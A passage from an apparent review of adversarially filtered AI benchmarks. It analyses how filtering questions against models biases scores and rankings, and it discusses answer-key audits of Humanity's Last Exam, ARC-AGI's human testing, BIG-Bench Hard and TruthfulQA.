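An examiner can also have people write new questions that a model fails. For ANLI, a test in the same format as MNLI, crowdworkers wrote questions, saw at once whether a model, called the adversary, had answered each one correctly, and had an incentive to write ones that it got wrong. The organisers ran three rounds, with BERT-Large as the adversary in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3. Before each round they trained the adversary on MNLI, SNLI and any ANLI questions already collected. AdversarialQA, which asks questions about a passage of text, has three separate sets, one written against each of BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

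Phang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI's questions. In round 1, about half the models performed at chance, and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, most models other than the largest DeBERTa ones did no better than chance, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse.

A model that couldn't answer the questions would still get about a third of them right by guessing. RoBERTa-Large must have had consistent tendencies that led it to wrong answers, and the writers had found them. The copy that Phang and colleagues scored had not been trained on the ANLI questions used to train the writers' adversary. But the two copies shared a base model, so retraining an adversary on other data doesn't necessarily make it fair to compare its score with other models' scores.

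The results on AdversarialQA were milder: scores fell as the adversary got stronger, but almost all models scored above 20 out of 100 for overlap with the official answers, and stronger models still tended to do better. Only two of the adversaries used to build ANLI and AdversarialQA, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the models scored. That is too few to estimate how much a model's score typically drops when it was the adversary.

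### Why a vote on the panel cannot help

An example from Li shows why a panel member's own result can never raise its score on the kept questions. A panel has four members, A and three others, and a question is kept if fewer than half of them, so at most one, pass it. If none of the other three passes a question, it is kept regardless of A's result, and if two or three pass it, it is dropped regardless. A's result matters only when exactly one of the others passes, and then the question is kept if A fails it and dropped if A passes it.

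If an outside model replaces A on the panel, the test can lose only questions that A failed and gain only questions that A passed. A's score therefore rises or stays the same, by an amount that depends on the models. For example, if the test had 100 questions with A on the panel, and A passed 20, then removing 10 of its failures and adding 8 of its passes would give A 28 out of 98, or 28.6%. This holds for any panel size and any threshold, provided that the votes and scores are based on the same answers.

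*ARCH-B* used a panel of four models, and a single model's result often decided whether a question entered the main pool. Its examiners generated 2,200 questions and put 1,013 of them in that pool for human review. Of these, 610 had been passed by exactly two models, the most the rule allowed, so a pass by either of the other two would have excluded the question.

The algebra gives the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li estimated the size from stored results on MMLU and on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, using 100 random panels of models at each panel size. On BigCodeBench, the panels kept tasks that fewer than half of their members solved, the rule behind a published subset called BigCodeBench-Hard. On MMLU, they dropped questions that more than half of their members answered correctly, the rule behind MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Li then replaced one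 member with an outside model and compared the replaced member's score with the score it would have had if the same outside model had replaced a different member.

On BigCodeBench, voting lowered a panel member's score by 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models and by 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. Doubling the panel roughly halved the drop on BigCodeBench. Li's figures imply a drop of 8 to 10 points on either test for a panel of four.

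The penalty shrank more slowly on MMLU. When Li also removed the votes of other models from a member's family, such as Llama or Qwen, the MMLU penalty on a panel of 64 was about 1.7 points instead of 1. A large panel dilutes a model's own vote, but it may also contain more models from the same family, which tend to fail the same questions.

### Answers and models that never voted

An examiner can avoid the guaranteed penalty by scoring panel members on new answers. BigCodeBench can be used to estimate how much of the penalty would remain, because it has two prompts for each task, one with a detailed description and one with a shorter instruction. Li let panels of eight vote with their answers to the detailed prompts, then scored them on their answers to the short ones. Members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used to vote. About a third of the penalty remained across panel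 sizes from 4 to 64, and with the roles of the two prompts reversed.

The earlier worked examples separated failures due to chance from failures due to a lasting weakness, and the penalty that remains here comes mostly from lasting weaknesses. But one wording of a task can also be harder for a model than the other. If Li had run the same prompts again, the old and new answers would probably have agreed more often, and more of the penalty might have remained.

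The penalty also affected models that had no vote. For each of seven model lines, Li compared panels on which the line held four of the eight seats with panels on which it held one. When the line held four seats, its other models scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other lines. Li detected this effect in every line except Mistral, and it never reached one point.

In Phang and colleagues' experiment, models fell several places in the ranking when a related model was the adversary. The two findings are compatible because a single adversary decided which questions stayed in that experiment, and scores on the hardest versions were so close together that a small drop in score could move a model down several places.

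### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Random panels of models are convenient for experiments, but examiners choose theirs. MMLU-Pro filtered its questions with eight models, four of them from the Llama-2 line, and the surviving questions were then reviewed. Li matched question text and found 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions in the finished test. The models' individual votes are not available, so nobody can tell which of the missing questions were removed by the filter and which by the review.

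Five of the eight panel models had stored results on the original MMLU. On the kept questions, they scored on average 1.68 points lower than models with similar overall scores, after allowing for any difference on the full test. Results varied widely. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B did about a point better than expected. Li found a similar average loss of 1.57 points on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which offers up to ten answer options. But about one in seven randomly chosen groups of other models showed a loss at least as large on that version, so the result is weak evidence of a penalty.

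Li also counted how many pairs of models changed order between the full MMLU and the kept questions, and compared the counts with those for random sets of the same size.

| Models compared | Pairs | Changed order | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five panel models and 70 unrelated ones | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Those among them scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
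| Llama-2-7b descendants, each against an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

The order changed mainly among models near guessing level and among Llama-2 descendants. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full test got between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order on those questions means very little. Among models clearly above guessing level, the order changed no more often than it would on a random set of questions. This supports Phang and colleagues' explanation of their own scrambled rankings, although Li chose the 30% cut after seeing the results.

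The results for the Llama-2 descendants are harder to attribute to other causes. Li drew more random sets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the right answer. Only 34 to 44 of the 770 pairs changed order on those sets, so difficulty accounts for a small part of the 315 reversals. When the analysis included models descended from the panel, Li found 36 individual reversals large enough to stand out after allowing for the thousands of pairs tested. In all 36, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

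The reviewers had no obvious reason to remove questions that suited this line in particular. But the matched sets were still slightly easier than the kept questions, and Li does not attribute the whole difference to the panel.

### Experiments in which rankings held

A filter that removes a question only when every model in the panel answers it correctly changes the ranking much less. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) tested such a rule on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. Its filter dropped a random 90% of the questions that seven leading open models all answered correctly and with high confidence. It also dropped near-duplicates and questions that all seven could answer from the options alone.

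The filter removed 43% of the questions in MMLU and 69% of those in ARC, a science test. Scores fell considerably. For example, Qwen2-72B dropped from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. But the rankings of 29 models barely changed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between the original and filtered rankings.

Arithmetic explains much of this stability. Suppose one panel member passes 840 of 1,000 questions and another passes 820, and the filter removes 350 that everyone on the panel passed. Their scores become 490 and 470 out of 650, or 75.4% and 72.3%. Both lose the same number of correct answers, so their order cannot change. If a model outside the panel failed some of the 350, the filter removes those errors and the model gains on the panel, but few good models fail questions that seven others answer with confidence.

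The gap in this example grows from 2 points to about 3, but it still comes from 20 questions, so the evidence that one model is better is no stronger than before. Li summarises a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) that illustrates the same point with much more recent systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They found no statistically significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the top thirty. When they rescored the entries on only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved, the scores spread out and three adjacent pairs swapped places, but the differences between adjacent entries were still not statistically significant.

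BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order on this smaller set. Random sets of 148 tasks changed the order of between 615 and 975 pairs, so chance could explain the result, and Li could not confirm any individual reversal. This is weaker reassurance, though, because a comparison with so few tasks would also miss a moderate bias.

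Comparisons between models with similar scores can also be unreliable even when the correlation across the whole ranking is high. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, answered about equally well after adjusting for overall ability, rather than questions that models fail. They divided the organisations and people who had released the models into two halves, chose questions using one half's models and scored the other half's, so no model's own answers could affect which questions it faced.

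Model rankings on the chosen questions had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with rankings on the full tests. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other on the full test changed order, compared with 11% to 25% on random sets of the same length and similar content. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen questions reordered no more pairs than the random sets did. This matters for adversarial revision because the models people most want to compare are often about a point apart, and a filter can unintentionally change the mix of questions.

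Selection can also work in the panel's favour. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, kept harmful questions that at least two of the five model families on its panel correctly refused to answer. Those five families might therefore be expected to score higher than other models. Claude and GPT models scored far above three models from outside the panel (8.81 and 8.75 against 6.17), but the panel's other three families did not. Some developers' models refuse harmful requests more reliably than others', so this comparison cannot show how much the selection helped.

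### A filter that stronger models get past

The case for adversarial revision is strongest when the questions it removes are defective. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove one defect from 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine publishes for choosing appeal judges. The defect is that a reader can pick the right option for many of them without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option this way 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

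Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options eight times in random order, with the question hidden, and dropped any item Haiku got right at least five times. This left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden. But GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of them right without seeing the question. In November 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. Apart from Haiku, most of the 18 models tested scored close to what their bias toward certain answer positions would produce.

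The filter did find a real defect. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% with the question hidden, so nearly all of them could often pick the right answer from clues in the options. But the filter could not find clues that Haiku was unable to use. Scores also fell more after the filtering for models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was 0.89 across 12 models but fell to 0.58 without one model that answered A to almost everything.

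GPT-5.6 might have remembered the questions, which had been public since 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it nearly word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the material. But they were no better at guessing the answers to those items than to the others, so memory seems unlikely to be the main explanation for their success. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6.

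Being able to choose the right option without seeing the question may not always point to a fault in the test. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and one of its wrong options differs from the right one by a single word that does not belong in the law. Someone who knows the civil code could spot that word without reading the question. GPT-5.6's high score with the question hidden may therefore reflect legal knowledge as well as skill at exploiting clues, and a filter that removed every item answerable this way would also remove some of what the test is meant to measure.

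With the question visible, most models scored much lower on the kept items than on the rejected ones, which suggests that filtering against Haiku did more than remove clues. Haiku scored 80.5% on the rejected items and 57.5% on the kept ones. Several models that had played no part in the filtering had similar or larger gaps, so Haiku's gap is not evidence that the filter penalized it in particular. GPT-5.6, the best model, scored about 96% on both sets.

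### Telling hard questions from bad ones

Faulty questions tend to survive an adversarial filter, so examiners need a way to find them. *SABRE* (2026), a system for building tests about images, keeps only the questions that one chosen model gets wrong, and people must then check every question it keeps.

In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) also have people take the test. If a question has a wrong answer key, skilled people should miss it about as often as models do. If people get it right and models do not, the question is probably sound and the models probably have a real weakness.

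The AdvScore measure uses item response theory to estimate how likely people and models are to answer each question correctly. Its main component is a margin μ, the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above the average for that group. The score for a question is μ(1 + κ)/(1 + δ), where κ rises from 0 towards 1 as the question separates examinees better, and δ is how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people. A positive score means the question is harder for models than for people.

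Sung and colleagues compared four sets of questions using answers from people and ten models. One was their own set, AdvQA. Trivia writers submitted 399 questions for it, watching two question-answering models respond as they wrote. An editor and expert players then cut the set to 182.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Variation δ | Separation κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
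| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Examiners designed all four sets to be hard for models, but two turned out to be easier for models than for people. When Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores for the same questions with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024, TrickMe's score started as the highest and then fell sharply, and FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022.

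Dividing by 1 + δ probably does not penalise ambiguous questions, although it is meant to. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could reasonably be answered with Atlanta or Tbilisi. They expect such a question to barely separate strong examinees from weak ones. The formula then gives every expert about the same chance of success, so δ is close to zero and there is no penalty. In the table, δ is highest for the two datasets that separate examinees best. Ambiguous questions still get low scores because μ and κ are close to zero for them.

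There are also reasons to be cautious about AdvQA's lead over the other datasets. Its organisers gave prizes to writers whose questions had high AdvScores. The people who answered its questions included teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's human answers came only from crowdworkers. A set of questions will look more adversarial if better-informed people answer it.

The method also needs people who outperform the models. On a question about obscure mathematics, most people and most models may fail whether the answer key is right or wrong, so the margin will be near zero either way. If models become better than the available experts, the margin will be negative even for sound questions. AdvScore is therefore most useful for abilities that people still have and models lack. Examiners need another way to check answer keys on the hardest academic tests.

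### Applying the results to current models

Li's argument about voting is algebraic, so it applies to GPT-6 as much as to Llama-2. The sizes of the penalties are less certain to apply to newer models. Li had one stored run per model and prompt format, and drew panels at random from models of widely varying ability. Today's examiners tend to pick a few of the strongest models from a few developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A small panel of leading models could therefore penalise models related to its members more than Li's random panels did, but no experiment described here measures this.

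Many newer tests require an open answer, so a model that cannot solve the problems scores close to zero instead of the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Rankings near zero are still unreliable. A model that solves 2% of 1,000 tasks has 20 correct answers, with a standard error of about 4, so two models with 18 and 23 correct answers are practically tied.

AFLite needs access to a model's internal representations, which the companies that make the leading models generally do not provide. Examiners therefore filter with the models' answers, which depend on how the models are run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved far more of the Leipzig questions with a code interpreter than without one. Filtering with its answers from runs without the interpreter would have kept questions that it could already solve with ordinary tools.

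Ovcharov's experiment comes closest to current practice, but it used a single, fairly small adversary and removed questions for only one kind of defect. A better test would repeat Phang and colleagues' design with several leading models as adversaries in turn, using questions drawn at random from a well-defined domain. Researchers would then run every model again, including the adversaries, on the filtered questions and on a new random sample from the same domain. Comparing the two results would show how much a present-day filter understates its adversary's ability and whether it changes how the best models rank.

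## The record of benchmarks built from questions that models failed

Newer models now do well on several benchmarks built from questions that earlier models failed. The records of these benchmarks are harder to interpret than an experiment, because models, training data and testing conditions all changed together. But they cover current models, and in some cases outsiders have checked the questions.

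### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature in January, is a full account of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects. They first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

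The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers cut these to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers then approved the 2,500 public questions and kept another set private.

The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. A question that the models could answer earned nothing, however well it tested its subject.

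The organisers also encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, if a model got it right by faulty reasoning. Adding choices makes sense because a model that guesses is right 20% of the time with five options and 10% of the time with ten. But the advice corrects only undeserved successes. If a model reasons well and makes an arithmetic error in the last line, it still fails the question, and the question goes forward.

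### From 3% to almost half

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all four models to filter the questions, so these scores come largely from questions the models first failed and then got right on another try. The organisers left such questions in and cautioned that "small inflections close to zero accuracy" are weak evidence of progress.

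Later models improved by much more than small inflections, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 21.6% and GPT-5 scoring 25.3%. Bad luck in the filter models' first run can't explain the gap, because their published scores already include their recovery from it. A model that wasn't used in the filtering might also gain from having different weaknesses, but two results suggest that this advantage was small. DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1. Claude 4 Sonnet, which is newer than any of the filter models, scored 7.8%. If being new to the questions added ten points, both should have scored higher. Most of GPT-5's lead therefore came from greater ability or from preparation for an exam whose questions were already public.

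*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, November 2026) puts the best score without tools at 46.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. This figure comes from a small news site and concerns a model older than Anthropic's current ones, so the true best score may be higher. An item-by-item record of answers to the questions that Phan and colleagues published gives 45.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 52.2% for a system that combines several models. But it covers only the text questions, and only 39% of the possible system-question pairs, so its figures shouldn't be ranked with the one from Voss.

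Voss also reports that human experts lead the best model by more than 40 points, which would put them at 87% or above. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' finding that experts dispute about 15% of the answers. Nobody is an expert in all of the exam's subjects, so any such figure must combine results from many people, each answering in their own field.

### Audits of the answer key

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the official answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse's agent, Crow, looked for published evidence for and against each answer. Independent experts also took part. FutureHouse estimated that published work directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. It found support for about half and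 classed the remaining fifth as open to interpretation.

One of its examples was a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse pointed out that theory predicts oganesson would be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The models had failed this question, but a chemist who gave the ordinary answer would also have been marked wrong.

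FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors had to show that models failed, but reviewers did not have to confirm a solution if that would take more than about five minutes. The organisers confirm in the Nature paper that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. As in the earlier examples of wrong answer keys, keeping only the questions that models failed would have concentrated any errors. If the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and 3% had wrong keys that no model matched, those faulty questions would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

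The organisers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They attributed much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure to the counting rule. Their own rate was 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, and 18% if several experts discussed the question and its author could reply. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. For the whole public exam, students from leading American universities worked through two samples of 200 questions, and the organisers arrived at a final rate of 15.4%.

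Using several reviewers and giving a right of reply is a better procedure than relying on a single objection. The organisers also say that some answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up. This defence is weaker because, although it may be true, it leaves outsiders unable to tell such an answer from a mistake.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because they lacked the expertise or the experts disagreed. Many of the corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score. The table gives accuracy on the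 text-only questions, with separate columns for those whose wording or official answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
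| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam, so roughly a quarter of the text questions must have changed. That share is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but the corrections fixed garbled notation as well as wrong answers.

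Correcting the faults raised the scores of all seven models without changing their order, so the original exam was a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much any of them knew.

All seven models also did better on the changed questions than on the corrected exam as a whole, Grok by 14 points. One would expect this if wrong keys had let easy questions through the filter. A sound question reached the exam only if it was hard for the filter models, but a question with a wrong key could get in even if those models had solved it. Once the key is corrected, that question may be easier than most of the exam.

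But models also helped the correctors, producing up to eight attempts at each question and suggesting some of the repairs. If the experts sometimes deferred to a plausible answer that several models shared, models would score too well on the corrected version. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The team works for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the corrections don't seem to favour Qwen3-Max, which gained no more than its rivals.

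Corrections mattered less when models were weaker. In April 2025, Phan and colleagues removed the errors that readers had reported, along with questions that were easy to look up, and scores hardly changed. A model that can solve only one sound question in twenty loses little to wrong answer keys, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway. A model that can solve half loses half a mark on average for each wrong key. The same questions have therefore become a less accurate test as models have improved.

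Wrong answer keys also affected the organisers' finding that models gave wrong answers with great confidence. The organisers had treated this as a failure by the models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of its apparent overconfidence was therefore confidence in correct answers that the original key had marked wrong.

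The organisers plan an updated version, HLE-Rolling, which will add new questions and corrections. They expect researchers to move to it once errors in the original prevent models from scoring any higher.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and people find most of them easy.

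*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, states its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people. Whenever models close the gap, the designers build a new version around something models still do badly. This resembles adversarial revision, but the designers change the type of task in response to models' results, whereas HLE's organisers accepted or rejected individual questions.

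The second version kept the grids and combined several rules in one puzzle. People's average solving time rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. The third version replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

| Version | Human check | Early AI score | Later AI score |
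|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two people scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (winner of a 2020 competition) | More than 85% (OpenAI's o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | About 3% (o3) | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two people finished each game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra), depending on the set-up |

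The third version's scoring makes weak results look even weaker. If a person typically needs h actions for a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)², so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns 1%. Later levels also count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth one-fifteenth of the total. A model would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%, if it finished only the first level of every such game and took three times as many actions as a person. Opus 4.6's 0.5% could therefore mean that it finished many opening levels but took far more actions than a person would.

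By June 2026 the record had risen only to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% in another set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

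The 37-point gap between these results comes from the testing conditions, since the model and the games were the same. The standard set-up gives rival companies' models the same interface, but the second is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember earlier turns without taking notes. Results in the standard set-up were also erratic. Astra scored 35.2% with extra reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a low amount, although more reasoning normally helps.

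### Preparation for the puzzles

The Foundation believes that developers' training data came to include many ARC-style puzzles, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3's written reasoning. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still referred to green and magenta and matched them to the numbers ARC uses for those colours, so it must have seen ARC material before.

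This shows familiarity but not how much of the score depended on it. The private puzzles were new to the model, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on those that worked. The private puzzles would then resemble ones it had practised.

For the third version, the Foundation therefore made the private games differ in kind from the public ones. It also paid researchers to write software that guides a model through games like three of the public ones, to test how much such guidance could raise scores. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without the program. Public scores can thus rise greatly with no gain in general skill. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a program that was given as much human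 guidance as possible and scored 95.3% on the public games.

Astra's results come from the semi-private games, which the Foundation uses only to test models through their developers' servers. These results are much better evidence than a score on the public games. They don't rule out practice on invented games of the same general type, but that practice would have had to prepare Astra for mechanics deliberately left out of the public games.

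### What human testing can defend

ARC's designers can point out that ordinary people have solved everything in their test, a defence that HLE's designers lack. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and no instructions. ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people finished.

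This is a strong defence against faulty items. If two strangers independently finish a game, it can be finished by reasoning and its scoring works. HLE's reviewers had no such assurance, because they mostly judged questions without solving them.

"Humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game, but it is a much weaker guide to what people in general can do. A typical person would score far lower. For 25 public games, the Foundation published 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. Two of the games had only two finishers each, out of 14 and 12 attempts. The Foundation made the private games harder than these. The 42% may slightly understate the players' ability, because they earned $5 for each game they finished and so had a reason to abandon a difficult one and try another.

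The rule of two also admits some games because their testers were lucky. Suppose only one person in ten could finish a certain game. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. Among such games, those that passed would have an average recorded success rate of 23%, more than double the true rate. Filtering against a model biases its score the other way, by keeping items on which it was unlucky. Testing the selected games on new people would give a fairer human score.

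The earlier versions have similar problems. The 97% and 98% in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) are the scores of two people who took the first version's private test. In *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study, crowdworkers averaged 76% on the public training set and 64% on the harder public evaluation set. On the second version, nine or ten people tried a typical puzzle in the semi-private set, and about five solved it. A model that scores 85% on that set is well ahead of the average tester, but it looks worse than people on a leaderboard that lists the human score as 100%.

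momom2, writing on an online forum, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% is fair. The games were still ones that some untrained people could finish and that the best models of March 2026 could not, and no choice of scoring rule produced that difference.

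This also limits the defence. A designer can show that a gap between people and models exists using only some tasks that people can do and models can't, but measuring the gap's size would require a representative sample of everything people can do. Human testing removes broken items from a test, but it doesn't restore the shared skills that the designers left out because models already had them.

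### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

BIG-Bench was a collection of more than 200 language tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks on which no previously tested model had beaten the average human rater. Because they selected whole tasks, including the easy questions, models started at around 50% instead of near zero.

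The same paper then showed that the selection depended heavily on how the models were prompted. When the researchers gave models examples of step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's Codex improved from 56.6% to 73.9% and beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. The model itself had not changed between the two tests. Many of the tasks had seemed too hard for models because earlier testers had asked for an answer straight away.

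By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 of its tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. Each new task called for a similar skill but was harder, and they kept revising until two Google models both scored below 70%. This is adversarial revision with the list of skills fixed in advance, similar to the earlier suggestion to set each skill's share of a test before looking for harder items. Skills that models had mastered therefore stayed in the test.

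The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the new version, and the best model trained for extended reasoning scored 44.8%. Those figures are harmonic means, which depend mostly on the lowest task scores. A model with 80% on one task and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of 9.4%. The harmonic mean is useful for checking whether a model has any serious gaps, but comparing it with the ordinary averages on BIG-Bench Hard would greatly exaggerate how much harder the new version is.

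### TruthfulQA's two halves

TruthfulQA, from 2021, is unusual because it includes both filtered and unfiltered questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans wanted questions likely to make a model repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

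The main finding was that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Filtering alone could have produced this result, because the designers had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 got right but had not done the same for the smaller versions. With only the filtered questions, nobody could have told whether greater size made models repeat more falsehoods or whether the largest model scored lower only because it had been used to filter the questions.

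Larger models were also less truthful on the unfiltered half of the questions, so the filter was not the only cause of the pattern. In a separate family of models that was not used for filtering, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than a much smaller one. Larger models did better on plain trivia questions that had the same wording but no popular falsehood to repeat.

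The unfiltered half is still biased towards subjects where GPT-3 was weak, because its writers had just spent a long time learning what fooled GPT-3 and wrote the new questions with that experience in mind. Leaving the questions unfiltered did avoid selecting on GPT-3's lucky and unlucky answers. A third set, written by people who had never seen GPT-3's answers, would have been better evidence.

Later gains on the test are hard to interpret for a different reason. Many developers reported scores on its multiple-choice version, and in 2025 Turner and Kurzeja found that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. The filter had removed questions that GPT-3 could answer in its own words, but this did not stop a later model from exploiting patterns among the options.

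### Did the gains appear elsewhere?

If a higher score on one of these benchmarks reflects greater ability, the same models should also do better on tasks chosen without regard to whether models had failed them. The evidence for this is strongest for HLE, at least in mathematics, which makes up 41% of its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two achievements that remembering HLE's answers could not explain: gold-medal results at the world finals of a university programming contest, and formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

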